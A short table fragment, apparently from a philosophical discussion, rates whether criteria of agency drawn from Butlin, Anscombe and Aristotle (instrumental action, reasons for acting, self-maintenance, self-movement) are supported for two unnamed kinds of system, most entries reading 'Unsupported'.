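| Action | Butlin: learned instrumental behaviour | Supported, given reinforcement learning | Unsupported |
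| Action | Anscombe: "Why?" asks for its reason | Undecided | Unsupported |
| Good of its own | Self-maintenance | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| Self-movement | Aristotle: it starts from the mover's own cognition and desire | Unsupported, since nothing seems good or bad for it | Unsupported, for the same reason |
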